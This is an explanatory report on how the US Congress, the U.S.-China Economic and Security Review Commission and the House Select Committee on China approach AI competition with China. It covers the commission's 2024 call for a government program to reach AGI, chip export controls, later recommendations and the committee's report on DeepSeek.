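# What the US Congress and its commissions say about dealing with China on AI

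## Who speaks for Congress on China and AI

The United States Congress has no single policy on dealing with China on artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2021, its members and the commissions that advise them have variously argued for racing China to build the most powerful systems, keeping Chinese AI models out of the United States, withholding American chips and know-how, and talking to Beijing about dangers that both countries face. Some members hold two or three of these positions.

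Much of the material comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a panel of appointed experts, and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (the Select Committee), which is made up of House members. Outsiders easily confuse the two. Neither can pass a law or send a bill to the floor for a vote.

### The commission and the Select Committee

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in October 2000 through that year's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense law to which members attach many of their China provisions. The statute, reproduced in the USCC's *Charter*, requires the commission to report on what trade and economic ties with China mean for national security. The majority and minority leaders of the Senate, the Speaker of the House and the House minority leader each choose three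 of the 12 commissioners for renewable two-year terms, according to the USCC's *About Us*. Each party therefore picks six commissioners, regardless of which party holds the majority in either chamber.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission can hold hearings, take testimony under oath and obtain information directly from the Pentagon, the CIA and any other federal agency, but its statute gives it no power to subpoena a company. By December 1 each year, it must send Congress a report, in public and classified versions, with recommendations for Congress or the president. It also gives congressional offices confidential help with legislation, so its influence on a particular bill can be hard to trace. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* came out on November 18, 2026, when Randall Schriver was chair and Mike Kuiken was vice chair. One chapter covers China's attempt to control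 the whole chain of AI technology, from silicon wafers to finished models.

The Select Committee is younger and much less secure. The House set it up in January 2023. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 11* (2023) lets it investigate and make recommendations but gives it "no authority to take legislative action on any bill or resolution." A House resolution binds only the House and does not go to the president, so the committee exists under the House's own rules and expires with each two-year Congress unless the new House renews it.

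The House renewed the committee in January 2025 and changed its task. *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025), from the Congressional Research Service, which prepares research for members, compares the two mandates. The first was to investigate how far the Chinese Communist Party had advanced in economics, technology and security, and how it was competing with the United States. The second is to make policy recommendations on "countering" the party's threats, which now include ideological ones. The committee therefore starts from the premise that China is a threat, which is worth remembering when reading its findings.

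The Speaker appoints up to 24 members to the House Select Committee on China and names the chair, consulting the minority leader on 11 of the seats. Unlike the USCC, the committee therefore has a built-in majority for whichever party controls the House. It can also subpoena testimony and documents, which the USCC cannot do, and its *Rules of the Select Committee* let the chair alone issue the subpoenas.

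That power, and the publicity that goes with it, explains how a committee without legislative authority has changed what companies and agencies do. ChinaFile's *The Committee that Ended the Age of Engagement?* (2024) credits the committee's scrutiny with putting Wall Street and Silicon Valley on notice to police their own investments in China and with getting the Department of Homeland Security to inspect more small packages, neither of which needed a new statute.

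The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary panel that Congress created in 2018, delivered its final report in 2021 and then disbanded. Standing committees such as House Foreign Affairs can approve bills and send them to the floor, which the Select Committee cannot do.

### How much weight each document carries

The documents from these bodies differ greatly in who backs them, though press coverage tends to present them all as what "Congress" wants. The table lists them from least to most backing.

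| Document | Who has to agree | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Commission recommendation | Appointed commissioners | Congress and the president may ignore it |
| Letter | The members who sign | The recipient may ignore it |
| Committee report | A majority of the committee | Standing committees may take up its proposals |
| Introduced bill | One member | A text exists that a committee and a chamber can vote on |
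| Bill passed by one chamber | A majority of those voting in the House or Senate | The other chamber may pass, change or ignore it |
| Enacted law | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber over a veto | It binds agencies, companies and individuals |

Only the last row creates a legal duty for anyone outside Congress. The order of the first four rows is rough, because a letter signed by many members of both parties may be a better indicator of where Congress is heading than a bill with a single sponsor, even though the bill is closer to becoming law.

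Only some of what the House Select Committee on China publishes has the committee's formal approval. A formal report requires a majority vote at a meeting, with the names recorded, and any member may file a dissent. The chair can publish a letter or a statement without a vote. Witnesses do not speak for the committee either, since the rules entitle the minority party to call at least one of its own. The committee's website also promotes bills that belong to individual members. In October 2025, for example, the committee announced that its Republican chair, John Moolenaar of Michigan, was introducing the GAIN AI Act, a bill about American companies' access to AI chips.

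A proposal to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, failed once before a new version became law. Two House members, the Republican Mike Gallagher and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced a bill in December 2022. It died when that Congress ended a few weeks later, as all unfinished bills do. The two then became the first leaders of the Select Committee, which took the lead in drafting the new version, according to a National Review account cited in Newtalk's *民主黨重掌美國會 前白宮官員提5大建議籲保留美中委員會* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

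The new bill required TikTok's owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores. It relied on the legal category of "foreign adversary," which in the AI bills covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Because the Select Committee could not approve it, Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi introduced it in March 2024 as ordinary members, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 50 to 0 to send it to the House floor. The House passed it 352 to 65, but the Senate did not act on it. House leaders then attached a revised version to a foreign aid package that the Senate was eager to pass, and President Joe Biden signed the package on April 24, about seven weeks after the bill was introduced.

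The law's deadline for a sale was January 19, 2025. The next day President Donald Trump, newly back in office, ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he later extended the delay several times. A statute outranks everything else in the table, but its effect still depends on whether the executive branch is willing to enforce it.

### Three terms from the AI debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI at least as good as humans at all cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for it, so people who accept this definition can still disagree about whether a given system qualifies. The term matters in Congress mainly because the USCC recommended in 2024 that the government fund a program to build AGI before China does.

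An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the billions of numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers and sells access, so it can watch how customers use the model and cut them off. Once a developer publishes the weights, other people can alter the model and run it on their own machines without sending data to the developer, and the developer cannot take it back. A rule against a Chinese chatbot app, whose servers may be in China, therefore addresses a different risk from a rule against a Chinese open-weight model running in an American data center.

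Distillation means training a model to imitate a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute with China is over distilling American models without permission. This requires access to a model's answers, which a paying customer has, but not to its weights. Chip controls can make the training harder, but they do not stop anyone from collecting the answers.

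### Four things "engagement" can mean

Lawmakers who support or oppose engagement with China on AI may mean any of four activities. Their position on one implies little about their position on the others.

The first is buying and using Chinese AI, such as when an agency employee opens a Chinese chatbot or an American start-up builds its product on a Chinese open-weight model. This raises worries about data, hidden flaws and dependence. The No Adversarial AI Act is meant to address these worries by barring Chinese AI from federal agencies.

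Selling to China raises the opposite concern, that American goods will strengthen a rival. The US limits such sales mainly through export controls, rules that forbid sending listed goods or technology abroad or require a license to do so. The government can also loosen these controls. ABC News' *‘This is only the beginning’* (2026) recounts that in December 2025 the Trump administration authorized sales of the H200, an advanced AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government.

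Academic collaboration covers joint papers, student exchanges and university partnerships. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, listed it among the ways China steals technology at a Select Committee hearing in June 2026. John Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked the committee to use "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer." Yang and others at the hearing accepted that Beijing's efforts need checking, but argued that sweeping measures against students and researchers of Chinese descent would make the United States less secure.

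Last, the two governments can talk. They could hold a risk dialogue, in which officials discuss dangers from AI without making commitments, set up a crisis channel to warn each other about incidents, or reach an agreement with some means of verification. In September 2026 all eleven Democrats on the House Select Committee on China urged Trump to raise AI with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, according to the committee Democrats' *Press Releases*.

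Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, shows why the distinction matters. On September 18 he and two colleagues led 26 Democrats in a separate call for AI diplomacy with China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). By December he was promising to continue an investigation of Nvidia that includes its chip sales to China. These positions are compatible, because a government can restrict sales to a rival while negotiating with it, as Washington and Moscow did for most of the Cold War. Members disagree about whether the restrictions make the talks harder.

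### Who holds power, and what happens to the Select Committee

Republicans control both chambers until January 3, 2027. Democrats won the House and the Senate in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes that they will also have the power to subpoena from January. Hakeem Jeffries of New York is in line to become Speaker. Trump remains president and can veto bills, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

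This should affect investigations sooner than legislation. A subpoena needs no presidential signature, and Jeffries has already promised a wide-ranging inquiry into Nvidia and the Commerce Department, which administers most export controls. A China bill that Trump opposes will still need a good number of Republican votes. Getting them is possible, since several Republicans, including Moolenaar, have also pressed Nvidia over national security. Bills still pending on January 3 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

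Moolenaar chairs the Select Committee for the remainder of this Congress. Its top Democrat is Ro Khanna of California. The Office of House Democratic Leader Hakeem Jeffries (2026) announced in January that Khanna would succeed Krishnamoorthi, who was then running for the Senate. If the committee survives and Jeffries becomes Speaker, he would name its next chair.

The select committee's future is undecided. Its current mandate requires it to submit its findings by December 31, and the new House will vote on its rules in January. In a November statement from the House Select Committee on China (2026), Moolenaar argued for keeping the committee, citing the technology competition in AI and growing Chinese pressure on American allies. Khanna also wants to keep it. Newtalk reported that Meeks, who is set to chair Foreign Affairs, is trying to fold it into that committee, which he says is ready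 to oversee the administration's China policy.

Rush Doshi, who worked on China in Biden's White House, and Michael Wessel, an original member of the USCC, present both sides in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee*. They concede that the committee has no jurisdiction and overlaps with Foreign Affairs, Armed Services and two existing China commissions. But they argue that each standing committee covers only part of China policy, and that the select committee is the only China body in the legislative branch made up entirely of members of Congress.

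Their preferred version would have a new mandate and perhaps a new name. It would spend more time on rebuilding American industry and on human rights, and it would look for workable cooperation with Beijing on problems, such as AI, that they think nobody can solve without China. This would be a sharp change for the committee, whose current mandate is to counter the Chinese Communist Party. Folding it into Foreign Affairs would instead move the work to a committee that can approve bills, under a chair who has called for AI diplomacy, but China would have to share time with everything else on that committee's agenda. Meeks has told ABC News that his first priority is ending the war in Iran.

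## The commission's call for a government program to reach AGI first

The plainest call to race China on AI came from the USCC in November 2024. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) has 32 recommendations, the first of which is that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI. The Manhattan Project was the American effort that produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

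All 12 commissioners voted for the report as a whole, so the vote does not show how many would have ranked the AGI recommendation first, although they did agree to count it among their ten most important. Mike Kuiken told Axios in February 2025 that he had proposed the idea. He had earlier been senior national security adviser to Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, who appointed him to the commission, according to *The China Commission's Report*, ChinaTalk's interview with two of the commissioners.

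### What Congress would have to do

The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." These standards differ, because a system that did every kind of mental work as well as a competent professional would meet the first but not the second. A government that pays companies to reach AGI has to specify what counts as reaching it, so the difference could decide who gets paid. The commission's staff have not settled it since. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper by a USCC policy analyst, repeats the 2024 wording.

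The commission recommends that Congress give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" and funding for agreements with AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress normally funds agencies one year at a time, which is awkward for a company that has to spend billions on a data center before it earns anything from it. A multiyear contract, which the Navy uses to buy submarines, commits the government for longer, usually up to five years, and compensates the company if a later Congress cancels.

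Congress would also direct the defense secretary to give a "DX rating" to items in what the commission called the artificial intelligence ecosystem. The rating is part of the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which lets the government put its orders ahead of a supplier's other orders. DX-rated orders take precedence over DO-rated orders, which take precedence over ordinary commercial ones. An American supplier generally has to accept a rated order and delay other customers if it cannot serve everyone on time. Contractors pass the rating on by placing rated orders with their own suppliers. In 2007 the Pentagon gave a DX rating to the mine-resistant trucks it was rushing to troops in Iraq, and the manufacturers got priority for scarce parts and armor steel.

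MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, described the rating as giving AI programs top funding and resources. The part about funding is misleading, because a DX rating gives an order priority with suppliers, but Congress still has to provide the money. For AI, the rating could put a government-backed data center ahead of commercial customers for transformers, turbines and cooling equipment. It would do less to secure advanced chips, the scarcest input. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the USCC chapter behind the recommendation, notes that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes almost all of the advanced chips that American companies design, and American law cannot require a factory in Taiwan to fill certain orders first. The "ecosystem" could also include most of the computer industry, in which case the rating would do little to put one order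 ahead of another.

The commission's recommendation has no budget or deadline, and it does not name an agency to run the program or an owner for what the program builds. Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, a Reuters story from the day of the release, that the commission had stressed partnerships between government and business but had given no specific investment strategies.

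### The argument and its first step

The commissioners never set out their reasoning step by step. For the recommendation to make sense, though, all of the following need to be true, or at least likely:

- AGI is attainable, and soon enough to plan for.
- China is trying to get there first.
- Whoever gets there first keeps a lasting advantage.
- A government program would get there sooner than companies working on their own.
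- Losing the race would be worse than the dangers of running it.

Some of these can be wrong without undermining the whole case. If China is not racing, for example, the United States might still want AGI, but it would have much less reason to hurry.

The claim that AGI is attainable looks better today than it did in 2024, when MeriTalk called AGI theoretical. The commission offered no evidence for the claim, though forecasts were available. *Artificial Intelligence*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, gave 2025 to 2027 as the earliest likely dates. Most of that period has passed, and no developer has shown a system that meets the commission's full definition. Progress has still been very fast. Luong records that in 2025 models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek all reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International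 Mathematical Olympiad, and models have since gone well beyond school competitions. A planner in 2024 could reasonably take AGI seriously, even without an agreed way to tell when it had arrived.

### The evidence that China is racing

When the report came out, Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who was then a senior adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI, but the report's evidence supports a weaker claim.

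The USCC chapter shows that Beijing wants to lead in AI. In May 2017 Google's AlphaGo program beat China's best player of the board game Go, which Chinese commentators called a "Sputnik moment." Two months later the Chinese cabinet published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The commissioners also describe state investment funds, subsidies for Chinese-made chips and a national network for pooling computing power. They cite researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, who examined almost 2,000 contracts that the Chinese military awarded between April and November 2020. The researchers found 119 that appeared to relate directly to AI, mostly for things like autonomous vehicles and surveillance.

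A government can do all of this without trying to build AGI. For example, the 2017 plan set targets for the size of the AI industry, as industrial policies normally do. The commission's report, which is nearly 800 pages long, mentions AGI only when recommending that the United States race to reach it.

Their evidence also showed the United States comfortably ahead. The USCC cited an estimate that Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. Engineers and industry insiders told The New York Times in early 2024 that Chinese companies trailed in generative AI by at least a year, and Joe Tsai, chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, put the gap at two years or more. About 57% of the top 2% of AI researchers worked in the United States in 2022, against 12% in China. Baidu, another Chinese technology company, had introduced its chatbot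 with a demonstration that turned out to be prerecorded. But by June 2024 some analysts thought that two Chinese models had matched GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's best, on certain measures, and China's share of elite researchers had risen from under 3% in 2019.

The chapter also contains mistakes that anyone who worked with AI should have caught. The commissioners refer to "ChatGPT-3," which never existed. GPT-3 was a model, and ChatGPT is an app that OpenAI launched on a later one. They also call OpenAI, a company, "a closed model." These errors don't show that the commissioners were wrong about China or about how much AGI would matter, but they suggest that few people with technical knowledge checked a draft whose top recommendation was about AI. Leland Miller, another commissioner, told ChinaTalk that the staff regularly push back when commissioners want to say something that the evidence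 will not support. The published text shows no sign that they did so on the AGI race.

Kuiken told Axios that he had urged his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to announce one day that it was further ahead than anyone had thought. This defense did not depend on having found a Chinese AGI program. It gained some support in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones, two months after the commission had relayed estimates of a one- or two-year gap.

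Still, R1 was a surprise about what a Chinese company could do, not about what the Chinese government is trying to do. Kuiken's assumption is also compatible with any evidence, or with none. It is a good argument for spending more to find out what China is doing, but a much weaker one for a particular crash program.

The commission's own staff have since reported that Chinese officials mean something different by the term translated as "AGI." Translators render the Chinese phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general artificial intelligence." According to Luong, in Chinese documents it means AI with broad abilities, not a system that equals the human mind, and officials attach it to aims such as raising factory productivity. A reader who sees "AGI" in an English translation of a Chinese plan may therefore mistake an ordinary industrial policy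 for a race to superhuman AI.

Luong describes a Chinese strategy of getting cheap, open models into as many factories, offices and public services as possible. The Chinese cabinet made wide adoption the organizing principle of its AI policy in August 2025. Luong leaves open whether Beijing prefers this approach or adopted it because it lacks advanced chips. If the shortage is the reason, the strategy could change once China has more chips. Some Chinese companies also have more ambitious goals than those in their government's documents. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had named AGI as his goal in interviews before the commission reported. The public evidence points to a race among companies in both countries, but it does not show a Chinese state program of the kind the commission wanted the United States to start.

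American politicians have misjudged a race like this before. In the late 1950s, many warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. The warning helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military buildup. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

### Whether the winner would stay ahead

The USCC wrote that the country that secures a lead in key technologies, especially those with "first mover advantages," will tip the balance of power and profit from it far into the century. It did not explain why AGI would be one of these technologies. The atomic bomb was not a very good example of one, because the Soviet Union tested its first in 1949, four years after the United States, with the help of spies inside the Manhattan Project. China followed in 1964 with Project 596, which the commission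 cites as an example of Chinese determination.

There is a better argument for reaching AGI first than the one in the report. Many copies of a system as good as the best scientists could work at once on designing its successor. The country that had it first might then improve its AI faster than its rival, turning a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close. AGI would differ from the atomic bomb in this way, since having a bomb does not help anyone build a better one.

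A lead in AI is hard to keep because ideas and models spread between countries. The USCC reported in 2024 that Chinese companies were relying almost entirely on American open-weight models. By 2026 they were also contributing their own methods. Luong credits DeepSeek with popularizing, among open frontier models, a design that saves computing power by using only the relevant parts of a model for each step. That design is now standard in leading models. Luong also finds that the American lead narrowed dramatically in 2025, despite a large gap in resources. By Luong's figures, xAI used about 33 times as much computation to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for its largest model of that year. A runaway lead is still possible once AI does most of the research, but Congress would be betting on a break with the pattern so far.

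### Whether a government program would be faster

Kuiken told Axios that the program would have to consist of contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Those companies already had plenty of money. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google made at least $350 billion of capital investments in AI in 2025 and were on course for more than $400 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Luong cites. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or $30 billion to $40 billion in today's money. Bloomberg Intelligence put investment by the main Chinese cloud companies below $40 billion for 2025, although Bank of America had forecast up to $98 billion for China as a whole.

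Supporters of a program can answer that the companies have enough money but need electricity, building permits and equipment that takes years to arrive, and that governments can help them get these faster. This is the best argument for the DX rating, but it does not require a Manhattan Project, because Congress could ease permits for power lines without making AGI a national goal.

The proposal is also odd in a chapter where the USCC lists among China's handicaps the "inefficiencies inherent in its state-directed innovation system." The commission cites work by Luong, then at the Georgetown center, and two colleagues on the investment funds through which Beijing steers money into favored industries. They found that most of the funds fall short because of unrealistic goals, bureaucracy, poor management and fear of risk. Baidu's chief executive complained that China had too many large language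 models and was wasting computing power on them.

The chapter also includes counterexamples. State support helped give Chinese companies a clear lead in batteries and electric cars, and government research programs get some of the credit for a Chinese supercomputer that was for a time the fastest in the world. But engineers already knew how to make batteries and supercomputers and needed to do it at a larger scale. Nobody knows for certain what it takes to build AGI, so a large program may scale up the wrong approach.

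This was a real danger in late 2024. American labs had made most of their progress by training ever larger models on ever more data, and Luong describes how that approach was beginning to yield less for each extra unit of computation. In February 2025 OpenAI presented GPT-4.5 as its largest model and the last to rely mainly on this kind of scaling. Much of the improvement that year came from more efficient designs and from further training after the main run. Competing companies changed course within months. A government that had just signed five-year contracts for bigger training runs would have had trouble doing so that quickly.

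### Whether losing is worse than racing

When Axios raised the possibility that humans could lose control of AGI, Kuiken replied that most people would rather see the US government have the capability: "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." He acknowledged that there would be risks and said that the country would have to confront them. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, said he did not think the Trump administration was completely averse to regulating AI. He said he would worry more about complacency while China surged ahead.

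Kuiken's answer is persuasive about the danger of an authoritarian government getting and using a powerful tool, but Axios had asked about the danger of a system escaping its builders' control. A preference for American democracy only helps if Americans can control what they build, and the recommendation does not mention safety testing, oversight or conditions for stopping.

Deciding whether to race requires comparing the expected harm a race would prevent with the expected harm it would cause. The first is how much an American program would reduce the chance of China getting AGI first, multiplied by how bad that would be. The second is how much hurrying would raise the chance of a disaster, multiplied by how bad the disaster would be. The commission gave some idea of how bad a Chinese lead would be but did not address the other three quantities. Elsewhere in the chapter, the USCC reports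 that experts in both countries worry about AI pushing commanders into hasty decisions and about each side corrupting the data that the other's systems depend on, but the commissioners did not apply the same caution to the program they proposed.

If Beijing has no crash program for AGI, an American one named after the atomic bomb project also gives it a reason to start. Beijing would view a government that wants AGI for national security differently from a company that wants to sell it, particularly when the government plan runs through the defense secretary. A federal program could therefore change what China does, even though American companies have announced for years that they are building AGI. How much this matters depends mostly on whether China was already racing, the question on which the report had the least to offer.

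### How well the Manhattan Project fits

Asked what the program would involve, Kuiken told Axios that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program had both been contracts with industry. DuPont and other companies did build and run much of the bomb project's machinery. But the Army owned the sites and the uranium, and the government owned the bombs, so no contractor could have sold one to another customer.

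Under an ordinary contract, an AI company would keep the model's weights and the right to sell access to them. Kuiken wants the US government to have AGI, but his plan might give it only a subscription. To achieve what he describes, Congress would have to decide who owns the weights, who can use the system and who can order it switched off. The commission did not address these questions, which are the hardest ones its proposal raises.

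Secrecy is another difference. The Washington Times (2024) described the commission's model as "the secret World War II-era crash project," though secrecy did not keep the bomb from the Soviet Union. The commission announced its version in a public report. The companies it would hire sell their models to millions of people and compete for staff who move between labs. A secret program would have to cut its researchers off from most of these customers and outside colleagues, which would probably slow them down.

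The Manhattan Project's scientists also knew what they were trying to make. By the end of 1942 they had produced a controlled nuclear chain reaction in Chicago, and they knew from physics roughly what a weapon would require. When they tested one in July 1945, it was clear that it had worked. Apollo had a similarly clear goal. An AGI program, by contrast, would be working toward a definition that contradicts itself.

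Germany had a nuclear program, and fear of it drove many scientists to join the American one, but it never came close to producing a bomb. Allied investigators had worked this out by the end of 1944, yet the American project continued, and only the physicist Joseph Rotblat left. The original Manhattan Project is therefore a precedent for racing against an opponent who has mostly dropped out, and for continuing after learning this. Supporters of an AGI program could fairly reply that nobody knew this in 1942 and that assuming it would have been reckless. They would still need a plan for what to do if China turned out not to be racing.

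### What Congress did with the idea

Two years on, Congress has not set up the program. When Kuiken and Schriver spoke to Axios in February 2025, they were still presenting the report to members and officials, and Congress was busy with a large budget bill.

Congress did not commit itself to a race to AGI, but it did order a study that covers much of the analysis the commission had skipped. The NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The senior defense officials on the committee must examine where advanced AI is heading, including technologies that could lead to AGI, and what adversaries are doing in the same field. They must also propose how the military should adopt and oversee such systems. Their report is due by the end of January 2027, so the newly Democratic Congress will receive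 it.

Congress has adopted a version of at least one other commission idea. Kuiken told ChinaTalk that the BIOSECURE Act, a bill to keep certain Chinese biotechnology companies out of federally funded work, began as a commission idea. Congress later put a version of it into the same defense law. That proposal gave members a specific prohibition to vote on, while the AGI recommendation would have required them to design most of the program themselves.

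In November 2025, Trump also compared a government AI program to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. His order launching the program, called the Genesis Mission, directs the Energy Department to build a shared AI platform to speed up scientific discovery in fields such as energy and materials. It does not commit the government to reaching AGI.

### The recommendations of 2025 and 2026

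The commission did not publicly repeat its call the following year. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) does not recommend an AGI program. One entry, on competition with China in advanced technology, refers Congress to a classified annex, so what it recommends is not public.

The commission then applied the language of racing to quantum computers, which use the physics of very small particles to do some calculations far faster than ordinary computers can. It proposed a national goal called "Quantum First," under which the United States would gain a computing advantage by 2030 in codebreaking and code-making, drug discovery and materials science. This proposal is much better developed than the AGI one because it sets a deadline, names three fields in which to measure success, and lists the laboratories, training schemes and software institute that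 Congress would fund. The commission also explained that being first would matter because a powerful enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most digital communication.

The USCC was also more open about its evidence than in its 2024 report. It wrote that, for the purposes of the recommendation, it "presumes that China is actively racing" to build AGI and is probably hiding its most advanced work. Members of Congress can disagree with that, but they know it is an assumption. The 2024 report contained no such statement about AGI.

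The 2025 recommendations on AI were mostly about chips. The Commerce Department would require tracking technology on advanced chips that fall under export controls. Chinese customers could no longer buy chips that were above a certain performance level but not banned outright. They could only rent computing time on them over the internet, from providers who verified their identities and reported suspicious use. The reasoning is that renting lets the United States cut off access later, which it cannot do once a chip has been shipped.

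A year earlier, the USCC had treated this kind of remote access as a loophole. Its example was iFlytek, a Chinese voice recognition company that Washington blacklisted in 2019 and that then rented the Nvidia chips it could no longer buy. The 2025 proposal would make supervised remote access the official channel. That only works if the checks on customers can catch a company that rents through a front.

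The USCC also wanted the national security adviser to chair a task force on robots, drones and other autonomous systems. Under this proposal, the Pentagon would build and field such systems quickly, Commerce would widen export controls on them, and the Labor Department would retrain workers they displaced. The State Department would, among other things, coordinate with allies on arms control for autonomous weapons, which is the closest the 2025 list comes to diplomacy about the dangers of AI.

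The 2026 report has 30 recommendations, ten of which the commission singled out as most important, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language news summary. The report's AI proposals deal with Chinese models already in the United States and American chips bound for China. Chinese open-weight models would need an independent security assessment and a time-limited authorization before anyone used them in critical infrastructure, national security work or with sensitive personal data. Developers would also have to disclose more about where their models came from.

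Under the proposal, companies that export advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sale did not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs for advanced wafers, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and the specialized packaging that joins the parts together. As Radio Free Asia describes it, the proposal assumes that some sales will go ahead, unlike the rental-only rule of 2025. The Trump administration was already allowing H200 sales by the time of the proposal.

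The commission also proposed a plan for data, which AI developers need as much as they need chips. Data brokers would have to get people's consent before selling their personal information, and could not pass sensitive data to anyone under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, even with consent.

Radio Free Asia's summary of the 2026 report mentions no program to build AGI. Kuiken and Schriver, who had defended the idea in 2025, were leading the commission by then, so it did not fade for lack of support from the leadership. The commission may have moved it to the classified annex, or decided that companies were racing hard enough without federal help. Its interests had also changed. The Luong paper, written eight months before the 2026 report, warns that China could win by spreading good-enough AI through its factories and collecting the resulting data, which reaching AGI first would not by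 itself prevent.

The published 2025 list does not include talks with China about AI risks, and Radio Free Asia's account of the 2026 list mentions none. The USCC discussed such talks briefly in 2024. It acknowledged that China had attended Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023 and had met American officials in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but it called this engagement "surface-level" because Beijing would not commit to limits on military AI. In one of its examples, China did not respond publicly when an American official invited it to promise that only humans would control nuclear weapons.

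That example was out of date when the commission published it. The text was current to October 11, 2024. On November 16, three days before publication, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

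## The DeepSeek report and its four accusations

DeepSeek's R1 model upset estimates of the American lead in AI in January 2025. On April 16, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), released the committee's report on the company, *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The report accuses DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to the Chinese state, altering its answers to suit the CCP, training its model on outputs taken from American models, and running it on restricted Nvidia chips.

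The evidence is stronger for some of these accusations than for others. DeepSeek openly stores user data in China, but the committee's best evidence about training comes from a document that OpenAI, a competitor, gave the committee privately.

### How the committee built its case

The report is 18 pages long, according to The Washington Times (2025). The argument and recommendations fill about 11 of them, and the rest includes 43 endnotes and a chart of DeepSeek's ownership. The committee relied on news stories, blog posts by security companies, Chinese laws, corporate filings and what American AI companies told it. It describes no technical tests of its own.

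Most of the report's notes cite sources that anyone can look up, but some of those sources support less than the committee claims. Other claims have no note. The summary cites research by Graphika, a company that studies online networks, for the claim that accounts linked to China promoted R1 when it came out. The committee never identifies the research or returns to the subject. The report opens with an unnamed American AI executive's estimate that the US lead is closer to three months than to 18.

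Some of the evidence relies on guilt by association. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied under a professor whose research includes drone swarms, and the company operates in a state-subsidized technology district in Hangzhou. Neither fact shows that DeepSeek does anything for the government.

DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment, according to *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (Huot-Marchand, 2025). The company's account therefore comes mostly from its privacy policy and scientific papers.

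### User data and the Chinese state

DeepSeek acknowledges in its privacy policy that it sends users' data to China. According to the committee, this includes chat histories, device details and the way a person types. Chinese law can force a company to hand over data it stores in China. Stewart Baker, a former senior official at the National Security Agency, thought DeepSeek's data was likely to matter more for national security than TikTok's, because people tell chatbots things they would never put in a TikTok video.

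The committee also claimed that the data passes through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. The claim began with Feroot Security, a Canadian cybersecurity company that found heavily disguised code on DeepSeek's web login page. The code pointed to China Mobile systems for checking users' identities. The Associated Press asked two academics, Joel Reardon and Serge Egelman, to check the code independently, and both confirmed the link.

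But *Researchers link DeepSeek's chatbot to Chinese Mobile* (Tau, 2025) reports that neither the researchers nor Feroot saw any data go to China Mobile when they logged in from North America. Reardon thought the code was probably active for some users or login methods. The code could have an innocent purpose, such as a login option for China Mobile's customers, but nobody has established that either. The researchers analyzed only the website, not the mobile app.

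The committee acknowledged in the body of its report that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed." The summary omits this caveat and presents the China Mobile route as a finding.

The committee also noted that DeepSeek sends much of its data without encryption, and wondered why anyone would design an app this way. Carelessness is a more likely explanation than espionage, because DeepSeek receives the data whether or not the app encrypts it, and leaving out encryption mostly helps other people intercept it. The lack of encryption is still a good reason to avoid the app.

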